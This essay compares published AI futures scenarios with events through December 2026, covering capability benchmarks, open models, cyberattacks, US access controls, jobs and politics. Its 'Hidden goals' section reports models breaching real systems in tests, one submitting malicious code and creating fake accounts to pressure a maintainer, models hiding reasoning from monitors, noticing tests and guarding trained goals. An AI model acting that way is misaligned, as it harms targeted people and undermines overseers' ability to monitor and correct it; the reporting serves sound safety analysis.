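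Even two versions wouldn't prove that the scenarios caused the change, because the Treasury might have insisted on gradual cuts anyway. Officials could write down their recommendation just before and just after the workshop, which would take ten minutes. A better test would be to give the same plan to several similar teams, have half use the scenarios and half hold an ordinary policy discussion, and compare the weaknesses they found. McLean admitted to the Lords that her session with the permanent secretaries was "not a proper experiment" because "there were no replicates", so nobody could tell whether a discussion was difficult because of the scenario or because of the people in the group.

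A plan can also legitimately pass a stress test unchanged. If GO-Science counted only altered policies, it would encourage teams to make changes for appearances. It would do better to publish a short annual list of the plans departments tested, the scenarios they used and whether they changed anything, with a total for the confidential cases. The list would also show whether other departments were leaving out the slow-progress scenarios, as DHSC did.

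## How the assumptions about AI capability compare with 2026

The health department left out the slow-progress scenarios because it assumed AI would be advanced. That choice is partly supported by the fact that, by December 2026, AI had passed several of the limits that scenario writers had set for 2030, but it had not passed others that matter a lot in hospitals.

### What counts as failure

Scenario writers want contrasting futures, so most of their scenarios will never happen. That doesn't make those scenarios wrong, and they can still expose bad plans. A set of scenarios fails when events fall outside the whole range it covers. For example, if every scenario kept robots in factories until 2030, but by then robots were cooking in ordinary homes, a ministry could have tested its plans against the entire set and still been unprepared.

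The scenarios describe 2030, so a check in 2026 can settle only some of their claims. It can disprove a claim that AI in 2030 still won't be able to do something, such as a week's work unaided. One solid demonstration is enough, because developers seldom lose an ability once they have it. But nobody can disprove a claim that AI will do a year's work by 2030 until that date arrives. An early check can therefore rule out a low scenario, if AI has already passed the limits that define it, but not a high one.

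The evidence also has to match the statement, so a model that succeeds half the time doesn't meet a standard of reliable work. Unreleased models count, because GO-Science scores capability by the most capable general-purpose systems, regardless of who can use them.

### The extremes of the 2023 British set

In AI Disappoints, the 2023 scenario with the least capable AI, GO-Science assumed that AI would improve only somewhat by 2030, with the big laboratories "only just moving beyond advanced gen AI". AI has already advanced further than that. GO-Science's 2026 report describes how chatbots have turned into agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little help.

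Such agents were near the top of the range of capabilities in the 2023 scenarios. In Unpredictable Advanced AI, the scenario with the highest capability score, they appear only in the late 2020s and come from open-source developers. Real agents arrived earlier, and the big laboratories built the best ones.

Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge went further, describing one company's system that, as 2030 approaches, works on the same task for days or weeks, sets its own sub-goals and completes almost any task without specific training. Part of this has happened. In early November 2026 a research system run by the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*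 (November 2026). But working on a theorem for three days doesn't show that a system can complete almost any task, which is the ability that made the scenario frightening.

AI Disrupts the Workforce has become less plausible for a different reason. In that scenario, companies turn away from general-purpose AI and tune models for particular jobs, but developers have since moved towards general-purpose models. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes general-purpose models designing new proteins, a task for which scientists usually use specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and choose candidates, so the narrow systems in the scenario remain relevant.

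### Progress Stalls was out of date on publication

In the OECD's lowest scenario, the best AI systems of mid-2030 "closely resemble the most capable systems of 2025". Hobbs and colleagues assume that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate levels off at double the 2025 figure. That is 274 minutes, which they give as 4 hours.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 4 hours 49 minutes in November 2025, after the paper's evidence ended. By February 2026, when the paper came out, the best figure was 12 hours, more than two and a half times the limit. The margin was much smaller at an 80 percent success rate, where the same assumption gives a limit of 52 minutes and the leading model in February managed about an hour.

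Broader measures don't show a plateau either. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174, beating the earlier trend of about 14 points a year. The change is starker on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues reported that the best score had risen from 2 percent in 2024 to 20 percent in 2025. By September 2026 it was 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026).

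Progress Stalls is therefore no longer a plausible description of AI in 2030, though AI progress could still stall. Even if models stopped improving tomorrow, they would already be much more capable than the scenario assumes, so a plan that relied on AI going off track in any task longer than an afternoon would still fail.

AI may soon pass the limit in Progress Slows too. The scenario's software limit for mid-2030 is two days, which means at least 48 hours of human work because the paper counts 24-hour days. The 12-hour figure would reach 48 hours after two doublings. At the OECD's rate of one doubling every seven months, that would happen in April 2027. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, or one doubling every 3.6 months, which gives September 2026.

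Those dates are projections, and the measurements behind them are weakest for tasks of this length. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that the group timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the times for the rest. This evidence alone doesn't justify dismissing Progress Slows, but a ministry that treats the scenario as a cautious guess about 2030 is probably planning around the AI capabilities of 2027.

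### Novel insights and the mathematics of autumn 2026

In the newest low scenario, a slow trajectory that GO-Science published in June 2026, AI in 2030 remains limited at producing novel insights. The lowest capability score is for AI that supports discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Within six months, AI had produced a series of mathematical results that are hard to reconcile with either statement.

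On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). About 45 percent of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

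On 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (December 2026) explains that the model constructed "exotic" spheres, spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. Mathematicians had not known whether any existed, so the result counts as a novel insight.

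Even on the slow trajectory, GO-Science expected AI to beat experts in fields where computers can check the answers. But its examples for that trajectory are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, and it adds mathematics only on the next trajectory up, where progress continues. This weakens any defence of the slow trajectory based on computers' ability to check mathematical answers, as does the fact that a proof checker can only confirm an idea that someone or something has already had.

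A better defence is that humans contributed to the results. People chose the problems, and the mathematician Carlo Pagano guided the Google DeepMind agents that proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (December 2026). That result was not autonomous, but many of OpenAI's were, at least once someone had set the problem, because a single prompt gives very little guidance.

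*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), by Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners, accepts that AI can solve major problems but argues that the real goal of mathematics is understanding. That may well be right, but it doesn't support the scenario, which set a limit on what AI could produce.

Experimental science fits the slow trajectory better, since nobody can check a new drug by running a program. About 11 percent of OpenAI's protein designs bound to their targets, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026), and people had to make and test the proteins to find out which. GO-Science lists forming hypotheses and designing experiments among hard-to-verify tasks, and doubts that gains in mathematics and coding will easily carry over to them. GO-Science could keep its slow trajectory by limiting AI's assumed weakness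 to fields like these.

Other parts of the trajectory set minimum levels of capability, so AI reaching them early doesn't contradict them. One is that AI writes nearly all code by 2030. According to Hobbs and colleagues, AI wrote about 29 percent of the Python code produced by American programmers in December 2024. Two years later it was writing most of the code at the leading laboratories, although the rest of the economy may take much longer. In Slow Burn, progress continues until 2028 and then falters. In software and mathematics, progress would now have to falter almost immediately to leave AI at the level the scenario describes.

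### What still fits the slower scenarios

AI remains unreliable in ways that most of the low scenarios predicted. The gap between the 50 and 80 percent figures above is one sign of this. A model that completes half of the tasks that take a person 12 hours may be dependable only for tasks that take an hour. In OpenAI's October results, the model made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems it received. Failed attempts do little harm in mathematics if a computer can reject them, but an office that sends the wrong payment finds out later, when the customer reports it.

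Models also differ greatly in how often they guess at questions they can't answer. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 percent of the questions it couldn't answer correctly in a test of factual knowledge. The same firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) puts the figure for Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 4 percent. When a model gives no answer instead of a wrong one, its user knows to look elsewhere. The gap suggests that guessing depends partly on how developers train their models, so a scenario shouldn't treat guessing as a permanent limit.

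Models' ability to learn after deployment has changed less. Developers still approximate it with larger working memories and retraining, and GO-Science warned in June 2026 that retraining can make a model forget earlier behaviour. Many systems also keep notes from past conversations, but an assistant with a note about how an office files its invoices doesn't get steadily better at the job over six months, as a new employee would. This weakness appears in the Progress Slows scenario and, in a milder form, in Progress Continues.

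Physical work is harder to judge because driving has advanced further than other physical tasks. In the slow British trajectory, robots do repetitive tasks in controlled places such as factories. Waymo's driverless cars already give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Over more than 270 million driverless miles, they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Driverless cars are closer to the OECD's Progress Continues scenario, in which robots handle some complex tasks in changing surroundings.

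The same cars also show the weakness that the slower scenarios describe. California barred them from freeways in November after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Driving is also a single skill that companies have spent many years on, so progress on it is weak evidence of whether a robot could clear a kitchen or turn a patient in bed. Hobbs and colleagues attribute the slow progress of general-purpose robots partly to a shortage of good training data, which better chatbots don't directly supply.

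### Statement by statement

| Statement about 2030 | Source | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories are only just moving beyond advanced generative AI (AI Disappoints) | GO-Science, 2023 | Spent | Agents complete software tasks that take people many hours |
| One system works on a task for days or weeks (Knife's Edge) | GO-Science, 2023 | Partly met | A proof on the third day of a run |
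| One system can do almost any task without specific training (Knife's Edge) | GO-Science, 2023 | Not reached | Weak learning on the job, unreliable long tasks |
| The best systems resemble those of 2025 (Progress Stalls) | Hobbs and colleagues | Spent | 12 hours against a 4-hour limit; FrontierMath up from 20 to 94 percent |
| AI completes software tasks of about two 24-hour days (Progress Slows) | Hobbs and colleagues | Close to the limit, perhaps past it | Two doublings from the February figure |
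| AI is limited at novel insights and can't drive breakthroughs alone (slow trajectory) | GO-Science, 2026 | Broken in mathematics, plausible in experimental science | OpenAI's proofs; protein designs that still need laboratory tests |
| AI writes nearly all code (slow trajectory) | GO-Science, 2026 | Well advanced at the leading laboratories | AI writes most of their code |
| AI struggles to retain skills learned after deployment (slow trajectory) | GO-Science, 2026 | Still fits | Models depend on notes and retraining |
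| Robots need controlled surroundings (slow trajectory) | GO-Science, 2026 | Broken for driving, plausible elsewhere | Waymo's city service and its failures on freeways |
| AI equals or beats people at nearly all mental tasks (Progress Accelerates, Take-Off) | Hobbs and colleagues; GO-Science, 2026 | Not reached | Reliability and learning fall short |

### Why the lower ends aged fastest

Part of the reason is that a comparison made in 2026 can show that AI has passed a scenario's upper limit, but not that it will fail to reach a scenario's minimum. A stall scenario also has to set its limits close to current capability. Hobbs and colleagues noted that AI would reach their plateau for software in six months if the trend continued. Their plateau for computer use was 3 minutes of human work, and the measured figure was doubling every four months. AI was bound to pass limits this close soon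 unless progress stopped at once, so the fact that it did doesn't mean the scenario was careless work. It would be a mistake, though, to keep using the scenario without raising the plateau.

Progress also sped up. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year after that. The post attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a large share of computing power. Hobbs and colleagues cite a similar estimate, that computing power for this training would grow tenfold a year until 2026 and about fourfold a year after that. The slowdown hadn't appeared in the Epoch index by November 2026. It may still come, but if it comes in 2027, AI capability will already be well above the OECD's lowest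 scenario.

The limits were also easy to disprove because they were worded so broadly. "Limited at novel insights" covers every subject, so progress in the fastest-moving subject was enough to make it false. Statements about particular kinds of work, such as handling objects in a cluttered room, have stayed accurate for longer and are more useful to a department that employs people to do that work.

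The OECD's choice of experts may have contributed. Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with actual progress and found that AI experts had expected progress to be too slow, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. The OECD chose its interviewees for their knowledge of computer science and robotics, and none of them worked for an AI company, so the interviews left out the one group that had overestimated progress.

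### Were the upper ends high enough?

The overall level of AI capability has stayed within the range of all three sets of scenarios. No system in 2026 matches people at every mental ability, as systems do in Progress Accelerates, or outperforms experts at almost all of them, as in Take-Off. Capability could hardly have exceeded the OECD's range, because one of its variants is superintelligence.

The scenarios' dates are less extreme than their capability levels. Take-Off, the fastest future in the British set, begins in 2029. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years until AGI, which also points to about 2029. Most forecasters disagree. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports a median expert date of 2050 for AI that beats top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming that it comes this century.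 Even so, a scenario meant to stretch officials should be set earlier than the median estimate of someone who follows the data closely.

The OECD's measure also stops too soon. Hobbs and colleagues record every task longer than a month as "more than a month", because they think the measure breaks down beyond that point. By October 2026 hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games, a job that had taken teams of volunteers years, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (October 2026). TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) points out that this work suits AI because a computer can compare the result with the original. These projects show that, for some checkable work, the interesting differences are now among tasks longer than a month, which the OECD's measure groups together. The projects don't show that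 AI can manage years of work alone, because people still ran them.

The biggest gap in the range of scenarios is a future in which AI's abilities are extremely uneven. Hobbs and colleagues and GO-Science both recognise that AI is good at some things and poor at others, but in their scenarios its abilities mostly rise together. The OECD's variants usually move a few scores by one level, and none combines mathematics beyond the best human experts with the poor on-the-job learning of today's models. A hospital with such an AI might get the best possible staff rota, which a computer can check, but still have to tell the AI every morning what the night shift had learned about a patient.

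## How the assumptions about markets, security and politics compare with 2026

Capability is one of six uncertainties in the latest British scenarios. The other five depend on what companies, governments, criminals and voters do, and they can reverse quickly. In the summer of 2026, for example, the United States imposed an export ban and lifted it within three weeks. Events up to December 2026 are therefore a weaker guide to 2030 for these five uncertainties than for capability, but they can still show whether developments placed in separate scenarios can happen together.

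### Open models and the companies ahead of them

In one British scenario, Open Frontier, open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, and many companies compete. In another, Transformation Economy, two American companies hold nearly the whole market, and open models are about 18 months behind.

The measured gap is much closer to the one in Open Frontier. GO-Science puts it at around three months, which it considers relevant to the race between developers but "almost nothing" for adoption by society. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a longer estimate of four to eight months, based on other organisations' data. For cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

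To measure the cyber gap, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about as well as each open one and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations.

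If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the faster rate in *METR Time Horizons*, then when the leading model can handle 12-hour tasks, a model seven months behind can handle tasks of about three hours. A model 18 months behind can handle tasks of only about 22 minutes. A police force that planned for the 18-month gap would badly underestimate what criminals could do with the models they download.

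The gap could widen again. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will repeat them. For the gap to stay within seven months, an open model would have had to match both by November. GO-Science asks officials to look for signs like this that are tied to a date.

In Open Frontier, businesses switch to cheaper open models and the leading companies lose value. Instead, by Benjamin Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached a combined $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, even though open models are cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, the open GLM-5.2 cost AISI $6.12 per task and the closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. Many customers evidently pay a lot for models that are a few months ahead, or for the convenience and support that closed models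 offer.

Augmented Growth comes closest to the 2026 market, with several American companies in front and open models that have partly caught up. But GO-Science gives each scenario a single score for distribution and access, which covers both the number of leading companies and the quality of open models. In 2026 these two factors would have warranted different scores, which a middling 3 doesn't show.

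### Misuse by volume

In the 2023 Wild West scenario, no single system is especially dangerous, but criminals have so many cheap tools that the police can't keep up. Open Frontier is more alarming because AI runs cyberattacks that last for weeks and attackers generally outpace defenders.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes something close to the first version. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software agents designed to test an organisation's own defences. One of these, Artex, was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October. The agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but the NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses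 and that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks.

Other countries have had similar trouble. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). At that pace, the total for October would be about eight times that of a spring month. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count also includes ordinary hacking.

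The more alarming version hasn't happened yet. In AISI's simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through 20 hours' worth of work, even though the simulation had no active defenders. But the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure in Britain within two years, according to its publication *Cyber chief*. That means by late 2028, well before the end of the scenario.

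Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage depends on the target. An NCSC official argued in September that AI would favour attackers for now, because automated defences were not ready to work unsupervised (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). But software makers have been fixing flaws at record rates. The Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A company that installs those patches may face the conditions described in Slow Burn, where defenders mostly keep up, while a hospital with old software faces those in Open Frontier. Officials who give the whole country one security score will miss this difference.

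The British sets also connect misuse mainly with open models, which is only partly right. The NCSC mentions both cheap open models and illegal resellers of access to closed ones. GO-Science's evidence includes a Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. A ban on open models would not prevent the misuse of closed ones.

### Hidden goals

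In Take-Off, the leading AI system hides goals that it acquired in training, and its reasoning has become too opaque for anyone to verify.

AI systems have misbehaved seriously in 2026, though less secretly than in the scenarios. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. In a July test at AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026), researchers replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

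This is good evidence that a model's stated values are a poor guide to its actions. It is much weaker evidence of a secret long-term plan, because the model was doing a task the testers had given it, with its cyber safeguards switched off. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Apollo Research, October 2026) describes behaviour closer to that in the story. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its behaviour in training would affect later models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that a model could protect bad goals in the same way.

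The loss of visibility that Take-Off describes has already begun. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their reasoning shows. However, companies have not always given in to competitive pressure. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because it fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

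The 2023 scenario Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge matches 2026 better than Take-Off does in one detail. Its evaluators can't tell whether a system is well behaved or has recognised that it is being tested. GO-Science removed this dilemma when it rewrote the scenario, shortly before officials needed to consider it. When AISI repeated its test with newer Claude models, the models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested, so they may be safer or they may be better at noticing a test.

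### Who gets the newest models first

Take-Off also gives the most detailed account of state control, in which the US government gets new systems first, its Five Eyes allies second and the public last.

A rougher version of this began in June 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order directing security agencies to build a classified test of AI's cyber abilities and a voluntary process for reviewing unreleased models, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* reports that the review takes up to 30 days, compared with 90 in a leaked draft. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. GO-Science published Take-Off on 15 June, during the ban. The models became available again on 1 July.

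| | Take-Off | United States in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2029 | June 2026 |
| Control | A partnership of the government and the leading companies | Private companies, a "voluntary" review and export controls |
| Government's head start | Several months over allies, longer over the public | Up to 30 days before release |
| Allies | Limited access before the public | No published rule |
| Reason | An arms race with China over AI that outperforms experts | Mainly fear of cyberattacks |

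OpenAI's next release, GPT-5.6, also went out in stages. The company confirmed on 26 June that the model would go first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes these organisations as a small set of US companies and calls the arrangement licensing in practice.

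The June ban was in one respect harsher on Britain than the Take-Off scenario. In Take-Off, Britain gets access to models ahead of the public because it is an ally. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, describes the June ban as stopping foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's strongest model. GO-Science's high-adoption scenarios depend on Britain keeping its access to foreign models, but for 19 days it lost access to Anthropic's two most advanced ones.

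Nobody outside the process can say whether allies would do better next time. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says the administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) asks which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of interventions in individual companies without clear rules. The motive for the ban is also disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that it had more to do with a feud between the administration and Anthropic than with fear of the model.

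The scenarios lack that arbitrariness, because their governments act for strategic reasons and in a predictable order. The closest is CFG's Big AI, in which American firms suspend their services in Europe during a dispute over regulation. In June the government cut off access, though Europe had done nothing to provoke it. A department should therefore plan for an interruption at short notice as well as for a permanent queue. RAND's distinction between one developer and several doesn't help much, because the companies still compete while one government influences when they can release.

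### More code, and less to show for it

In the faster British scenarios, most businesses use AI by 2030 and mass job losses begin in 2029. In 2026 only about one British firm in four used AI, and GO-Science cites an estimate that 99 percent of use was for mental work on computers. Hiring had slowed more sharply for entry-level jobs and for jobs more exposed to AI, but GO-Science found little robust evidence that AI was the cause. This does not rule out mass job losses in 2029, but they would have to start from a low base.

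Programming should show the effects first, because AI is so good at it. One employer told its developers to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 of them and found that they doubled the number of code changes they submitted, with no rise in the share later reversed. The gains shrink between writing code and releasing software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes another study, in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. At the highest figure, developers did more than twice as much coding per release.

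In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026), 637 British and American researchers estimated that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. But 41 percent said their backlog of untested ideas had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

Policy Horizons Canada anticipated the bottleneck in human review better than the British or OECD teams did. One of its scenes shows a man checking an AI's decisions until midnight. The need for review protects some jobs for now, but it would stop doing so if employers decided that checking was no longer worth the cost, or if AI became reliable enough to check itself. A labour ministry could learn more from tracking how many people review AI's work than from tracking how many firms have bought AI.

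### Voters objected to the buildings

Scenario writers mostly expected the public to turn against AI because of unreliable systems or lost jobs, as in Transformation Economy. American voters turned against data centres first, opposing them in nearly every local ballot measure on 3 November 2026. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

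People can use a chatbot every day and still not want a data centre next door, so these votes don't measure opposition to AI itself. A company that loses in one town can also try another. But if local opposition spreads, public opinion will affect how much computing power exists and what it costs. GO-Science doesn't make this connection. It discusses energy and planning as limits on computing power, and treats public opinion separately, as an influence on who uses AI. Local opposition would slow automation even in places where people are happy to use AI, much as scarce computing power protects jobs in Augmented Growth.

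Public institutions have also restricted AI without waiting for job losses. New York City banned students from using generative AI in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026). The British scenarios exclude any such decision by the UK government under their policy-off rule.

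### Cooperation in speeches

The British scenario sets range from a new Cold War over AI to shared safety standards among allies. By late 2026 governments were talking about shared standards, but their actions mostly fell between these two outcomes.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). This is a change of direction. GO-Science notes that at the 2025 global AI summit, only Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the joint principles.

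The compact resembles the standards in Augmented Growth, but it is still a proposal. In that scenario, dangerous incidents lead allies to agree on standards. The incidents of 2026 have led to warnings, including one from the Five Eyes in June that AI would transform cyber operations within months, but not to a common rule on what developers may release. The closest equivalent is the American review process, whose contents are secret.

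China's position is more open than in most of the scenarios. An essay in the Communist Party's theory journal warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival (*What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, Qiushi, November 2026). A shared fear gives the United States and China something to negotiate about, but that is still far from an agreement. The essay does not solve the problem of checking compliance, which is why China's offer of a pause fails in CFG's Arms Race.

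Some of the most specific proposals have come from companies, which GO-Science's cooperation axis doesn't cover. OpenAI's leaders proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only when safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). Four days later, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that OpenAI's suggested measure was easy to game (Anthropic, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, December 2026). A scenario in which companies agree before governments do would be worth writing. It would raise the questions of who could enforce the agreement and whether rivals who agree to slow down are also protecting their profits.

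### A mixture, or the wrong combinations?

By December 2026 events had taken something from nearly every British scenario.

| Situation in 2026 | Scenario it resembles | What else that scenario assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Open models are a few months behind | Open Frontier | Progress slows and the leading companies lose value |
| Cheap tools increase the number of attacks | AI "Wild West" | AI is only moderately capable |
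| Evaluators can't tell good behaviour from awareness of a test | Knife's Edge | The economy depends on a system that may be AGI |
| The US government sees new models first | Take-Off | AI outperforms experts at almost all mental tasks |
| Most firms don't use AI | Slow Burn | Progress slows |
| A government proposes international safety standards | Augmented Growth | Allies have already agreed on them |

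GO-Science warned that the real future would include elements of each scenario, and it has. But the warning would have proved correct in nearly any year, because five scenarios about the same technology will always contain something that comes true.

An unexpected combination of features matters more if the writers had kept those features apart because they expected one to prevent the other. Finding both together shows that this expectation was wrong. Officials learn little from the combination if the features are unrelated.

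The scenarios are most clearly wrong about open models. GO-Science's experts had expected high capability to go with controlled access, and in the 2026 set open models nearly match closed ones only where progress slows. In reality, AI improved rapidly while open models caught up. GO-Science's evidence annex notes that the gap had shortened "despite rapid recent progress", but none of its scenarios combines rapid progress with a shrinking gap.

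The second assumption that failed was about state control. GO-Science reserved staged access for a scenario where AI outperforms experts at almost everything, but the US government acted years earlier because of one dangerous ability. The assumed link between capability and adoption is harder to judge. Businesses often take years to reorganise around a new technology, so low use in 2026 doesn't show that adoption will lag behind capability until 2030.

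A rough comparison with the 2023 scores shows how much the revision lost. On the old axes, 2026 might reasonably score 4 for capability, 3 for access, 2 for safety, 3 for use and 2 for cooperation. Adding up the differences on all five axes gives:

- AI "Wild West": 3
- Unpredictable Advanced AI: 6
- AI Disrupts the Workforce: 6
- Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge: 7
- AI Disappoints: 9

These scores are a judgement, but the Wild West remains the closest scenario if any one of them changes by a point. GO-Science lowered that scenario's capability score when it became Open Frontier, which moved its best match further from what happened next.

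The scenarios' combinations of assumptions could still prove accurate. The gap between open and closed models could reach 18 months by 2030 if American developers kept their best models secret and Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs. Officials have to plan before they know whether that will happen, but they aren't limited to the published scenarios. They could write a sixth to reflect the links between assumptions that haven't held, combining fast progress, open models a few months behind, American control over the best closed models and slow adoption by most firms.

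Suppose a British department runs a service on a closed American model and loses access for 19 days, as happened in June. In Take-Off, its best protection is an alliance that gives Britain early access. In the sixth scenario, it could also keep an open model ready on its own computers and switch to it within hours. The open model would be less capable, so the department would need to test it beforehand on a sample of real cases and decide which cases should wait for a person.
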